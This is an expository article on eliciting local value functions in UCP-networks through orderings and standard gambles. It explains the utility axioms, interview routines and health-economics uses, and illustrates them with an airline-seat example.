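# Eliciting local value functions with orderings and standard gambles

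## Utility over many attributes and the local value function

A local value function scores the possible values of one feature of a decision, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, while the features that affect those scores stay fixed. The idea belongs to multi-attribute utility theory, the part of decision theory that deals with options that differ in several respects, such as houses or rental cars. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have used this theory to write software that recommends an option to a person. Such software needs the person's preferences as numbers, and researchers call the process of getting those numbers preference elicitation.

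In *UCP-Networks*, Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2001) proposed a model of preferences and an interactive procedure for filling it in. The user first supplies the local value functions, and the computer then works out what else to ask. They thought users could often do the first step without much difficulty. To judge whether that is right, we need to define exactly what the user has to answer.

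### Outcomes, lotteries and utility

An attribute is one feature of a possible result, with a finite list of values. An outcome gives every attribute a value. For example, a traveller booking a long flight might care about three attributes: the flight time (daytime or overnight), the seat (window, aisle or middle) and where her bag goes (in the overhead locker or under the seat in front). "Overnight, window, bag under the seat" is one of the 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 outcomes. A utility function u assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes she likes better.

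A ranking would be enough if she could simply pick an outcome, but often she can't. A cheap fare may leave the seat to chance, and then she is buying a lottery, which in decision theory means any list of outcomes with a probability for each. The standard way to value a lottery is by its expected utility, which is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each weighted by the outcome's probability.

A ranking of outcomes is not enough to choose between lotteries, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows. Rain has a probability of 0.6. A walker who takes an umbrella will be dry but encumbered, and one who leaves it at home will be wet if it rains and dry and free if it doesn't. Suppose the utilities are 0 for wet, 5 for encumbered and 10 for free. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should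 take it. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The choice therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding a constant never changes which lottery is better, so the zero point and unit are arbitrary, and one can set the best outcome to 1 and the worst to 0.

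With N outcomes, fixing those two leaves N − 2 numbers to find. For the flight that is ten, which a patient traveller could provide. But the number of outcomes is the product of the number of values each attribute can take, so it grows quickly as attributes are added. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) models the purchase of a house with 20 attributes, none with more than four values, which gives 47,775,744 possible configurations. Its car-rental problem has 26 attributes and 61,917,360,000 configurations. At one answer per second, a customer would need about a year and a half for the house and more than 1,900 years for the car. Yet the paper's models have only 160 utility numbers for the house and 435 for the car, because they assume that utility is a sum of terms that each depend on a few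 attributes. Everything that follows depends on assumptions of this sort.

### Preference with all else equal

People seldom compare full outcomes when they talk about what they like. When the philosopher Hansson told his wife that a round table is better than a square one, he meant better than a square table of much the same height, wood, finish and price. Philosophers call this a *ceteris paribus* preference, from the Latin for "all else being equal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) traces the formal study of these preferences to books by Halldén in 1957 and von Wright in 1963.

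A *ceteris paribus* statement is only safe if the "all else" can sit at any level. Let X be a group of attributes and Y all the others. X is preferentially independent of Y if, for any two settings x₁ and x₂ of X and any two settings y₁ and y₂ of Y,

x₁y₁ is at least as good as x₂y₁ exactly when x₁y₂ is at least as good as x₂y₂.

The traveller's flight time passes this test because she prefers a daytime flight whatever her seat and wherever her bag goes. Her seat fails it because she wants a window to lean against overnight, but an aisle by day so that she can get up. Once the flight time is fixed, though, she ranks the seats the same way wherever her bag goes. The seat therefore has a weaker property, conditional preferential independence from the bag given the flight time.

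Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, in *CP-nets*, turned such statements into a graph, an idea that first appeared in 1999. For each attribute, the user names its parents, which are the other attributes that can change her order over its values. An arrow runs from each parent to the attribute. She then gives an order over the attribute's values for every setting of its parents, called a parent context. The traveller's graph is a chain from flight time to seat to bag, with two parent contexts for the seat (daytime and overnight) and three for the bag (one for each seat). Vassend (2026) points out in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* that graphs in this tradition encode whatever dependencies a person's preferences happen to have, which need not match causal relations.

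Orders of this kind don't settle most trade-offs. Suppose someone prefers a₁ to a₂ and b₁ to b₂, whatever the value of the other attribute. Then a₁b₁ is best and a₂b₂ is worst, but the orders don't determine which of a₁b₂ and a₂b₁ the person prefers. We need numbers to settle such trade-offs and, as the umbrella example showed, to evaluate lotteries.

### Utility as a sum of overlapping pieces

The simplest numerical model is a sum with one term per attribute. It requires additive independence, which means that a person cares only about the probabilities of each attribute's values, not about which values tend to occur together. This is a strong assumption, and Bacchus and Grove gave a small counterexample in *Graphical models for preference and utility* (1995). A person assigns utility 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being healthy only, 1 to being wealthy only and 0 to being neither.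 One lottery makes the four combinations equally likely, with expected utility 2. Another gives an even chance of both goods or neither, with expected utility 2.5. The person therefore prefers the second lottery, but any sum of a health term and a wealth term would rate the two equally, because each gives a one-half chance of health and a one-half chance of wealth.

The same person does satisfy a milder condition, utility independence, because her preferences among gambles on health are the same at either level of wealth. Utility independence is like preferential independence but stronger, because it covers lotteries over an attribute's values as well as the values themselves. For example, someone may rank seats in the same order when another attribute changes, but become more or less willing to gamble on them.

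Generalized additive utility, or GAI, keeps the sum but lets each term cover a small group of attributes, and lets the groups overlap. Fishburn introduced the model in 1967, and Bacchus and Grove gave it the name now common in artificial intelligence. The condition is again about lotteries. Take groups X₁, …, Xₖ that together include every attribute. They are generalized additively independent if the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probabilities to every combination of values within each group. This holds exactly when

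u = f₁(X₁) + … + fₖ(Xₖ)

for some functions f₁ to fₖ, which go by the name of factors. For the traveller the groups could be {flight time, seat} and {seat, bag}. She may care which seat goes with which flight time, and which bag place goes with which seat, but for any given seat she doesn't mind how flight time and bag place pair up.

GAI can represent any utility function, because a single group containing all the attributes trivially satisfies the condition. However, GAI is useful only when the groups are small.

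### The UCP-network and the flight example

A UCP-network combines this sum with the graph of conditional preferences. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman define it as a directed graph without cycles in which every attribute X has one factor f(X, parents of X). The factors must sum to the utility of an outcome, and the arrows must match the person's *ceteris paribus* preferences, so that each attribute is preferentially independent of the rest once its parents are fixed. Here is a network for the traveller, with one row for each parent context.

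| Attribute | Parent context | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | none | daytime 12, overnight 0 |
| Seat | overnight | window 10, aisle 6, middle 0 |
| Seat | daytime | aisle 8, window 4, middle 0 |
| Bag | window seat | under seat 1, overhead 0 |
| Bag | aisle seat | overhead 3, under seat 0 |
| Bag | middle seat | under seat 1, overhead 0 |

A daytime flight in an aisle seat with the bag overhead has utility 12 + 8 + 3 = 23. An overnight flight in a middle seat with the bag overhead has utility 0 + 0 + 0 = 0. These are the best and worst of the twelve outcomes. We can find the best one without search by starting at the top of the graph and picking the best flight time, then the best seat for that flight time, then the best place for the bag given that seat. Picking the worst value at each step gives the worst outcome. In a general GAI model, finding the best and worst outcomes can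 take much more computation.

The utilities also illustrate the GAI condition. Suppose the traveller has a window seat and is offered two lotteries. The first gives an even chance of a daytime flight with the bag under the seat or an overnight flight with the bag overhead, and is worth (17 + 10)/2 = 13.5. The second swaps the bag places and is worth (16 + 11)/2 = 13.5. The values are equal, as the model requires, so the pairing of flight time with bag place makes no difference.

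The shortcut from top to bottom works because parents outweigh their children. Suppose the traveller moves from a worse value x₂ of an attribute to a better one x₁ and changes nothing else. She gains in that attribute's own factor, but the move also puts each child Y in a different row of the table, where its current value may score lower. The gain has to cover the loss in every case:

f(x₁) − f(x₂) ≥ sum over children Y of [f(y, given x₂) − f(y, given x₁)].

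The other parents of X and of its children have the same values on both sides of the inequality, which must hold for all such values and for all values y of the children.

Changing from an overnight to a daytime flight gains 12 points. The largest loss from this change is 6 points, when the value of a window seat drops from 10 to 4. The seat has more cases, and the closest is the choice between window and aisle on an overnight flight. The window gains 4 points but, if the bag is overhead, loses the 3 points that an overhead bag earns on the aisle, so the window is still better, by 10 to 9. Each remaining comparison has a margin of at least 3 points.

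If the score of an overhead bag on the aisle rose from 3 to 5, the table would no longer be a UCP-network. The traveller would prefer the aisle with her bag overhead (11 against 10) but the window with her bag under the seat (11 against 6). Her order over seats would then depend on the bag, but the graph has no arrow from bag to seat.

Some preferences don't fit such a graph. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman give a utility function over two yes-or-no attributes with 9 for both, 8 for neither, 1 for the first alone and 2 for the second alone. The person wants the two to match, so her order over each attribute depends on the other, and arrows in both directions would make a cycle. They handle this by merging the pair into a single attribute whose values are the four combinations. This always works in principle, but merged attributes can have many values. Two attributes with four values each become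 one with sixteen, and ordering and scoring those is harder than doing the same for the traveller's three seats.

### The normalized form

The scores in the table mix two kinds of information. In the overnight row, 10, 6 and 0 show both where the aisle lies between the worst and the best seat and how much the whole choice of seat matters beside the flight time or the bag. To separate them, take the row for attribute X in parent context **u** and rescale it to run from 0 to 1:

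v(x) = (f(x) − lowest score in the row) / (highest score − lowest score).

The result v is the local value function for X in that context. Two trade-off weights make up for what the rescaling removed: π, the distance between the highest and lowest scores, and σ, the lowest score. The utility of an outcome is then the sum over attributes of

π · v(x) + σ,

with v, π and σ taken from the row that matches the parents' values in that outcome.

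Overnight, the seat row becomes window 1, aisle 0.6, middle 0, with π = 10 and σ = 0. By day it becomes aisle 1, window 0.5, middle 0, with π = 8 and σ = 0. Both rows now have the same range, so only the weights now show that the step from the worst seat to the best is worth more at night than by day. Finding the weights is a separate task that requires comparing full outcomes.

Flight time and bag have only two values each, so an order is enough to fix their local value functions, which in every context are 1 for the better value and 0 for the worse. In the whole flight example, the local value functions contain only two numbers that an order doesn't settle, the 0.6 and the 0.5. In general, an attribute with m values needs m − 2 such numbers in each parent context. The number of contexts is the product of the number of values each parent has, as the number of outcomes is a product over all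 the attributes, but there are far fewer parents. An attribute with five values and three parents with four values each already has 64 contexts and needs 192 numbers.

Treating 0.6 as a fact about the traveller is a problem because the factors of a GAI sum are not unique. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2005) shows that utility can be moved from one factor to another through an attribute they share. If u = f₁(x₁, x₂) + f₂(x₂, x₃), then adding any function of x₂ to f₁ and subtracting it from f₂ leaves u unchanged. In the paper's example, two entries of a factor, 10 and 5, are swapped although no preference has changed.

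The scores in the flight table can also change without changing the utilities. If we subtract 1 point from the aisle's score in both seat rows and add 1 point to both bag scores for an aisle seat, all twelve utilities stay the same and the parents still outweigh their children. But the aisle's score for an overnight flight is now 5 out of 10, so its local value falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The traveller's preferences alone don't determine whether the local value is 0.5 or 0.6, because it also depends on how the table divides utility between seat and bag. Any question meant to find the local value has to fix that division somehow.

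### What the 2001 paper proposed

Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman designed their elicitation procedure mainly to learn about the weights. They assumed that the user had already provided the graph and all the local value functions. The utility of every outcome is then a linear function of the unknown weights, and a computer can find the option with the smallest worst-case loss over all weights consistent with the user's answers so far. It then looks for the question whose answer would reduce that loss the most, and stops when the loss is small enough or no question is worth asking.

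Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman proposed eliciting local value functions in two steps. The user first orders the few values of an attribute in one fixed parent context. She then calibrates them with local standard gambles, which are choices between a value for sure and a lottery over the best and worst values in that context. For an overnight flight, the traveller would first rank window, aisle and middle. She would then consider a lottery between the window and the middle seat, and say what chance of the window makes it exactly as good as the aisle for certain. If she says 0.6, the local value of the aisle is 0.6. The researchers called this "a relatively unproblematic task" because there are few values, the context is fixed and the gambles are local. They reported no test with users, and their closing remarks ask for practical experience and empirical studies of UCP-networks in general.

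Her answer matters because the later questions refine only the weights and take the local values as given. Suppose the traveller overstates the aisle and answers 0.8. For the seat to outweigh the bag, the window's lead over the aisle, 0.2 × π, must now be at least the 3 points for an overhead bag on the aisle, so π must be at least 15. Her actual value of π is 10, so with the bag scores unchanged, the procedure would rule out the correct value before asking her about it.

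Two of the three authors were more cautious elsewhere. In the full account of CP-nets, published in 2004, Boutilier and colleagues wrote that typical users may not be able to offer much more than qualitative rankings of fairly limited outcomes. Such rankings would cover the ordering step but not the gambles. In *2534 Lecture 3*, a set of slides for a graduate course, Boutilier (2014) went through local gambles over the colour of a car and noted that the user has to specify a probability, which he marked as "difficult".

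## How a standard gamble turns a preference into a number

A standard gamble compares a sure result with a lottery that gives the best result with probability p and the worst result otherwise. The value of p that makes the two equally good, which is the probability Boutilier marked as difficult, becomes the utility of the sure result.

The reasoning is easiest to follow with full outcomes, because they specify everything about the flight. The two prizes, or anchors, are the traveller's best outcome, a daytime flight in an aisle seat with her bag overhead, and her worst, an overnight flight in a middle seat with her bag overhead. The sure result is a daytime flight in a window seat with her bag under the seat in front. The flight table lists the utilities of these three outcomes as 23, 0 and 17, so if the table is right, she should be indifferent between the gamble and the sure result at p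 = 17/23, or about 0.74. A local gamble over seats has the same form.

### The axioms

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on a person's preferences that guarantee such numbers exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents these conditions as four axioms about lotteries, and counts a sure result as a lottery with one prize.

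Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. Without it, an interview could reach a question she can't answer. Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* cites the game theorist Robert Aumann, who argued in 1962 that completeness may be the most questionable of the axioms because it covers hypothetical choices that a person will never face and may be unable to decide honestly.

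Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Together with completeness, it puts the outcomes in a single order, with a best and a worst to use as anchors. The usual defence of transitivity is that someone with circular preferences would trade A for B, B for C, and then C plus a little money for A, ending up with A again but less money.

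Continuity guarantees that an indifference probability exists. If B lies between A and C in the person's order, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. The axiom fails if one anchor is so terrible that she would not accept any chance of it, however small. Many people would probably accept the small risk of death in crossing a street to pick up a $10 note, even though they think they would never risk their lives for $10.

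Independence means that whatever two lotteries share doesn't affect which is better. For any C and any probability p above 0, A is at least as good as B exactly when a lottery giving A with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as one giving B with probability p and C otherwise. A person can therefore swap a prize for something equally good without changing what the lottery is worth to her. A higher chance of the best prize is also always better, so at most one probability can make her indifferent.

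Independence is also the axiom people most famously violate. In an example based on one by the economist Maurice Allais, a draw has 100 tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for sure and a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many people take the sure money. The second choice is the same except that those 66 tickets now pay nothing under either option, which leaves 34 tickets for $2,400 against 33 tickets for $2,500. Many people now prefer the chance at $2,500. Switching violates independence, because in each choice the 66 tickets pay the same under both options. One option in a standard gamble is always certain, so any special liking for certainty affects the answer.

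Stefánsson lists a fifth condition, the reduction of compound lotteries, which other presentations build into the set-up. It requires that only the final probabilities of the prizes matter. For example, winning £5,000 if a coin lands heads three times in a row must be as good as winning it by drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of eight balls.

### From the axioms to a utility

Let x₁ to xₙ be the outcomes, with b the best and w the worst. By continuity, for each xᵢ there is a probability pᵢ such that xᵢ is as good as a lottery that gives b with probability pᵢ and w otherwise. Setting the utility u(xᵢ) equal to pᵢ gives b a utility of 1 and w a utility of 0.

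Now take any lottery that gives each xᵢ with probability qᵢ. Independence lets the person replace every prize with its matching gamble between b and w. Reduction then turns the whole thing into a single lottery between b and w, in which the chance of b is

q₁p₁ + … + qₙpₙ.

This sum is the expected utility of the original lottery. Because she always prefers a higher chance of b, she ranks all lotteries by their expected utility.

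For example, suppose the traveller has an even chance of getting either the daytime window flight, valued at 17/23, or an overnight window seat with her bag under the seat in front, valued at 11/23. The average is 14/23, so this lottery should be as good to her as a chance of about 61% of her best flight. The interviewer doesn't need to ask about the lottery, because her answers for the two flights already determine its value.

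The argument also runs the other way. If someone maximizes expected utility and is indifferent at p, then

u(x) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when some utility function represents them in this way.

The scores of 1 and 0 for the anchors are a convention. With any other scores, indifference means that u(x) = p · u(b) + (1 − p) · u(w), and therefore

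p = (u(x) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w)).

Changing the zero or the unit does not change this ratio, and once the anchors have scores, every other utility is fixed. The scale is therefore unique except for its zero and unit, like a temperature scale.

This formula also rescaled each row of the flight table to run from 0 to 1, which is why a gamble is a natural way to measure a local value. But p only gives an option's position between the two prizes used as anchors. If the overnight window flight replaced the overnight middle seat as the worse prize, p for the daytime window flight would fall from 0.74 to (17 − 11)/(23 − 11) = 0.5, although the traveller's preferences would be the same.

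The number also can't be compared between people. Two travellers might both answer 0.74, even though one finds the worst anchor miserable and the best delightful, while the other sees little difference between them.

### Strength of preference and attitude to risk

People have long disagreed about whether gambles can show that an option scored 0.74 is about three quarters as good as the best flight, compared with the worst. Stefánsson describes two people who both insist that going from £0 to £50 is worth as much to them as going from £50 to £100. Offered an even chance of winning or losing £100, one eagerly accepts and the other refuses, and they explain that the first enjoys gambling and the second hates it. Expected utility theory has to represent the refusal with a utility function that flattens as money increases, because only the shape of that function can differ between them. Critics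 such as the philosophers John Watkins and Lara Buchak object that this confuses attitudes to outcomes with attitudes to risk.

A standard gamble has the same problem. One traveller might feel that the daytime window flight is halfway between the anchors, but hold out for a 74% chance because she dreads the risk of a middle seat overnight. Another might be calm about the risk and give the same answer because they think the flight is about three quarters of the way up.

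The economists Milton Friedman and John Harsanyi and the statistician Leonard Savage replied that utility is only a mathematical device for representing and predicting choices. On this view, it makes no difference whether a refusal comes from caution or from how the person values the prizes. Philosophers of economics answer that a mere summary of choices can't explain them. It also can't justify advice, because an adviser who recommends an option for its high expected utility needs utilities that exist before the choice.

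The economist Ken Binmore defends the theory by narrowing its scope. He points out that anyone who satisfies the reduction condition gets neither a thrill nor anxiety from gambling itself, since otherwise she would care whether the same odds came from one draw or two. Binmore holds that this restriction makes the utilities relevant to choices without risk. Stefánsson concludes that defenders must accept either that the theory leaves out attitudes to risk as such or that its utilities have little bearing on riskless choice.

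Software that recommends flights can use the same function to rank both risky and certain options correctly if the traveller satisfies the axioms and all her utilities come from gambles. This holds whatever mixture of attitudes the function reflects. Problems arise if someone combines those utilities with ratings that involve no risk, or treats 0.74 as a measure of how much she would enjoy the flight.

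### One interview, step by step

The interviewer first asks the traveller to name her best and worst flights. The interviewer then offers her a choice between the daytime window flight for certain and a lottery with a stated probability p of the best flight and 1 − p of the worst. The interviewer raises p if the traveller takes the sure flight and lowers it if she takes the lottery. They stop when the traveller can no longer choose, or when the remaining range for p is narrow enough, and the interviewer records p.

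Interviewers often show the probabilities with a picture. *Population preference values for treatment outcomes in chronic lymphocytic leukaemia* used a board with a probability wheel, a two-colour pie chart whose slices change size with p. *Cognitive impairment and preferences for current health* used a computer display of 100 faces, with a share of them blacked out to match the risk of death.

There are several ways to search for the indifference point. The fastest in the worst case is to halve the interval, also known as bisection. The indifference probability lies somewhere between 0 and 1, so the first question uses p = 0.5, and each later question uses the midpoint of what remains. With a true value of 17/23, the traveller's answers would be:

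| Chance of the best flight | Her choice | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | sure flight | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | lottery | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | sure flight | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 0.6875 | sure flight | 0.6875 to 0.75 |
| 0.71875 | sure flight | 0.71875 to 0.75 |

The interval starts with a width of 1 and each answer halves it, so after k answers its width is 1/2ᵏ. Here five answers leave a width of 1/32, and seven would bring it below 0.01. Taking the midpoint as the estimate gives an error of at most half the width.

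The procedure assumes that the answers are consistent with a single indifference probability. Suppose the traveller mistakenly takes the lottery on the first question. The search is then confined to values below 0.5, so even if she answers every later question correctly, the estimate can only approach 0.5. It will look precise but be about 0.24 too low. If the estimates keep approaching an earlier cut-off, the interviewer should therefore repeat the question that set it.

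A second routine, called ping-pong, alternates between high and low probabilities. *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire* gives the example of 100%, then 10%, then 90%. The first choices are easy, and they become harder as the high and low probabilities get closer together. With steps of ten percentage points, the traveller would answer at 100%, 10%, 90%, 20%, 80%, 30% and 70%, so it would take seven questions to place her between 70% and 80%.

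Titration moves the probability in one direction. If it started at 100% and went down by ten points at a time, the traveller would take the lottery three times and switch to the sure flight at 70%, so she would need four questions. If it started at 0% and went up, she would need nine. The number of questions depends on the answers, and *Time trade-off*, a comparison of interview methods in health research, warns that respondents may notice this and answer strategically to finish sooner.

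*A pilot Internet "Value of Health" Panel* nevertheless used upward titration on its website, because people had reportedly struggled with the alternating routine. The site also blocked illogical entries, such as taking the gamble at one chance of success and refusing it at a higher one. This keeps the answers consistent but hides a sign that someone hasn't understood the question.

### Adjusting the probability or the sure result

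In all of these routines the outcomes stay fixed and the probability varies. This is the probability-equivalence format. The certainty-equivalence format fixes the lottery and varies the sure result instead. For example, an airline might offer a passenger an even chance of a $100 refund or nothing, and ask what certain refund would be just as good. If she says $40, then with u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1,

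u($40) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

The first format measures the utility of a given outcome, while the second identifies the outcome with a given utility. Another even gamble, between $40 and $100, would identify the refund with utility 0.75. With more gambles like this, the passenger could trace out a whole curve using only even odds.

The two formats agree for a person who satisfies the axioms, though real people's answers often differ between them. Certainty equivalence needs a quantity that can vary finely, such as money or hours. It doesn't work for the traveller's seat, because the aisle is the only seat ranked between window and middle. The local value functions of a UCP-network are defined on short lists of values, so for many attributes the user must name a probability or answer enough yes-or-no questions to determine one.

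### From the first experiments to health economics

The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested measuring desires with gambles in 1926, but economists took up the idea because of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* illustrates their method with someone who is indifferent between $600 for sure and a lottery giving $1,000 with probability 0.6 and $500 otherwise. If $500 has utility 0 and $1,000 has utility 1, then $600 has utility 0.6.

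Friedman and Savage pointed out in 1948 that such measurements can also test the theory. Suppose the same person is indifferent between $1,000 for sure and a 20% chance of $10,000, with $500 otherwise. Then $10,000 must have utility 5, since 0.2 × 5 = 1. A 12% chance of $10,000, with $500 otherwise, therefore has an expected utility of 0.12 × 5 = 0.6, and she should find it exactly as good as $600. If she doesn't, she isn't maximizing expected utility. Anyone who elicits utilities can run the same kind of check by asking one more question.

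Frederick Mosteller, a statistician and friend of Savage, and Philip Nogee, a psychology student, put the theory to work at Harvard in 1949. Mosteller and Nogee (1951), in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, reported on ten undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard, who played with a dollar that they received at the start of each session. The experimenters showed a hand of poker dice and a prize. A subject could refuse to play, or roll five dice and win the prize if he beat the hand and lose 5 cents if he didn't. Refusing had utility 0 and losing 5 cents had utility −1, so if the chance of winning was P, a subject who was indifferent about a prize M satisfied

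P · u(M) − (1 − P) = 0, or u(M) = (1 − P)/P.

Thus, if a subject could beat a hand one time in six, the prize that made him indifferent to playing had utility 5. Mosteller and Nogee held the odds fixed and varied the prize because they thought most people are more familiar with money than with probabilities. Following a method from experiments on perception, they offered the same gamble repeatedly and counted a subject as indifferent if he accepted it half the time.

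Mosteller and Nogee obtained curves for every subject but one, whose choices were too erratic. The students tended to avoid risk and the guardsmen to seek it. Mosteller and Nogee then used the curves to predict choices between more complicated gambles. The predictions were less accurate than they had hoped, but right in their general direction. This is modest support, since the subjects' preferences fluctuated more than the axioms allow, even with months of practice and small real stakes.

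One objection was that people may not take stated probabilities at face value, which would distort any utility calculated from them. The philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel designed an experiment with nineteen students at Stanford in 1954 to get round this problem. They described it in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (Davidson, Siegel and Suppes, 1955). Both teams concluded that utility was measurable, but *Expected utility theory and experimental utility measurement, 1950–1985* (Moscati, 2017) traces a shift to scepticism from the mid-1970s about both the theory and the numbers it had produced.

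The method found a lasting use in health economics, where researchers need a number for how good it is to live in a particular state of health. They multiply that number by years of life to get quality-adjusted life years, which they use to compare treatments. *Guide to Design and Development of Health-State Utility Instrumentation* (Furlong, Feeny and colleagues, 1990) is a manual for building the interviews that elicit these numbers.

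*A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* (Robinson, Breckons and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 302 members of the British public online. The sure option was ten years with seizures, followed by death. The gamble gave ten years of perfect health with probability p and a painless death within a week otherwise. Respondents saw eleven values of p at once, in steps of ten percentage points, and marked a preference or indifference for each. Someone who takes the gamble at 60% but not at 50% values the state between 0.5 and 0.6. At a value of 0.55, ten years in that state count as 5.5 quality-adjusted years, and a complete cure would be worth another 4.5. The average utility ranged from 0.504 for one seizure a year without loss of awareness to 0.337 for at least one a week with impaired awareness.

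Death would have been an absurd prize in a gamble about a single day-long seizure, so Robinson and colleagues used a chained gamble. Respondents first valued a poor state of health against perfect health and death. They then compared a day with the seizure to a gamble between a day of perfect health and a day in the poor state. If the poor state has utility 0.3 and respondents are indifferent when the chance of perfect health is 0.4, the seizure has utility 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58. The second question resembles a local gamble over seats, with prizes close to the thing being valued. Its answer, 0.4, gives the seizure's position between those prizes, and the answer to the first question is needed to convert that position to the full scale.

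The outcomes in a standard gamble don't have to include death. In *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*, the interviewer might offer a choice between a good breast reconstruction for certain and a gamble with a 95% chance of an excellent one and a 5% chance of a poor one, and then lower the 95% chance step by step.

The usual alternative to the standard gamble in health research is the time trade-off, which George Torrance and colleagues developed as a simpler method. It involves no probabilities. The respondent chooses between t years in the state of interest and a shorter time s in full health, and the interviewer varies s until the two are equally good. The value of the state is then s/t, so someone who finds eight healthy years as good as ten years with severe asthma gives the asthma a value of 0.8. The division is valid only if the value of living in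 a state is proportional to the time spent there, which isn't true for anyone who could put up with the asthma for a year but not for ten.

Morimoto and Fukui (2007), in *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble*, reviewed 164 articles from 1966 to 1999 and found that the time trade-off was the most common method (40%), followed by simple rating scales (31%) and the standard gamble (29%). In a time trade-off, a traveller could say how many extra hours in the air she would accept to get a window seat instead of an aisle seat. But this adds a second attribute, flight time, and she would have to know how much the extra hours matter to her before she could use her answer to value the seat. With a gamble, she can value the aisle seat using only the other two seats and a probability.

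## Ordering the values of one attribute in a fixed context

A gamble over seats uses the best and worst seats as its prizes, and for the traveller these depend on the flight. The interviewer therefore starts by fixing the values of an attribute's parents and asking her to rank the attribute's own values from best to worst, then repeats this for every combination of the parents' values. The flight example takes six rankings: one for the flight time, two for the seat and three for the bag.

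Each question should be easy because the options differ in only one attribute. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, give the example of someone buying a desktop computer. She should have little trouble choosing between a Dell and an Apple with the same processor, disk, screen, memory and price. The choice is much harder if the Dell has a faster processor and a larger screen but less memory and a smaller disk, and costs €200 more. Software for learning preferences mostly asks people to compare two options at a time, which *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) attributes to the lower mental effort.

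### Why one ranking covers many outcomes

The traveller can rank the seats without saying where her bag goes, because of conditional preferential independence. Let x₁ and x₂ be two values of the attribute, **u** the fixed setting of its parents, and z₁ and z₂ any two settings of all the remaining attributes. The condition is that

x₁**u**z₁ is at least as good as x₂**u**z₁ exactly when x₁**u**z₂ is at least as good as x₂**u**z₂.

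She may have a particular setting z₁ in mind when she answers. Under the condition, her answer also holds for every other setting, so it doesn't matter which one she imagined. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, one answer about an attribute with two parents settles the comparison for all 2¹⁷ = 131,072 settings of the other 17 attributes.

The utilities from the flight table show the same thing on a small scale:

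| Flight time | Bag | Window | Aisle | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight | overhead | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Overnight | under seat | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Daytime | overhead | 16 | 23 | 12 |
| Daytime | under seat | 17 | 20 | 13 |

The window ranks first in both overnight rows, and the aisle ranks first in both daytime rows. But the gaps between seats depend on where the bag is. Overnight, the aisle is 1 point behind the window with the bag overhead and 5 points behind with the bag under the seat. We can therefore rank the seats without knowing where the bag is, but we need to know it to evaluate a gamble over them.

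The interviewer asks about flights to learn about the scores in one row of the seat factor. In a UCP-network, the flights and the scores have the same order because parent attributes outweigh their children.

### What the ranking does for the gambles

The top and bottom of each ranking become the anchors. Suppose the interviewer skipped the ranking for a daytime flight and reused the overnight anchors, window and middle. By day the traveller prefers the aisle to both, so she would choose a guaranteed aisle seat even over a 100% chance of the window, and no probability would make her indifferent.

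The ranking also limits where the d − 2 values between the best and the worst can go. Suppose an airline sold five kinds of seat, A to E, and the traveller ranked them in that order from best to worst. Once she has placed C at 0.6, B must lie between 0.6 and 1, and D between 0 and 0.6. This saves few questions. If the interviewer halves the interval each time, as in the earlier example, narrowing B's interval to a width of at most 1/32 takes four answers instead of five, and D still takes five.

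The limits are more useful as a check. If the traveller is indifferent at 0.5 for B, after ranking it above C and placing C at 0.6, at least one of her answers is wrong and the interviewer can revisit them. An interviewer who only offers probabilities above 0.6 for B would miss the inconsistency. The check also needs at least two values between the anchors, so it can't catch a wrong answer about the traveller's three seats.

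Answers about pairs of values can also fail to form a ranking. Someone might prefer the window to the aisle, the aisle to the middle and the middle to the window. Yes-or-no answers about all three pairs can come out in eight ways, of which six are rankings and two are circles. An interviewer who wants to ask as little as possible skips the third question when the first two answers imply its answer, and so never detects a circle. Asking about every pair takes only three questions for three values, but ten for five.

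### Counting the questions

There are d! = d × (d − 1) × … × 1 ways to rank d values without ties. Each comparison has two possible answers, so k comparisons can tell apart at most 2ᵏ rankings. A method that always finds the ranking therefore needs at least log₂(d!), rounded up, comparisons in the worst case.

Three seats have six possible rankings, so the bound is three comparisons. The interviewer can meet it by comparing two seats, then comparing the less preferred one with the third seat. If the third seat is worse, the ranking is complete after two questions. Otherwise, the interviewer asks one more question, comparing the third seat with the one preferred in the first comparison.

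The flight example takes at most ten comparisons: one for the flight time, up to three for the seats in each of two contexts, and one for the bag in each of three contexts. With the traveller's preferences, eight are enough if the interviewer always compares window and aisle first. Two gambles then place the aisle seat on an overnight flight and the window seat on a day flight.

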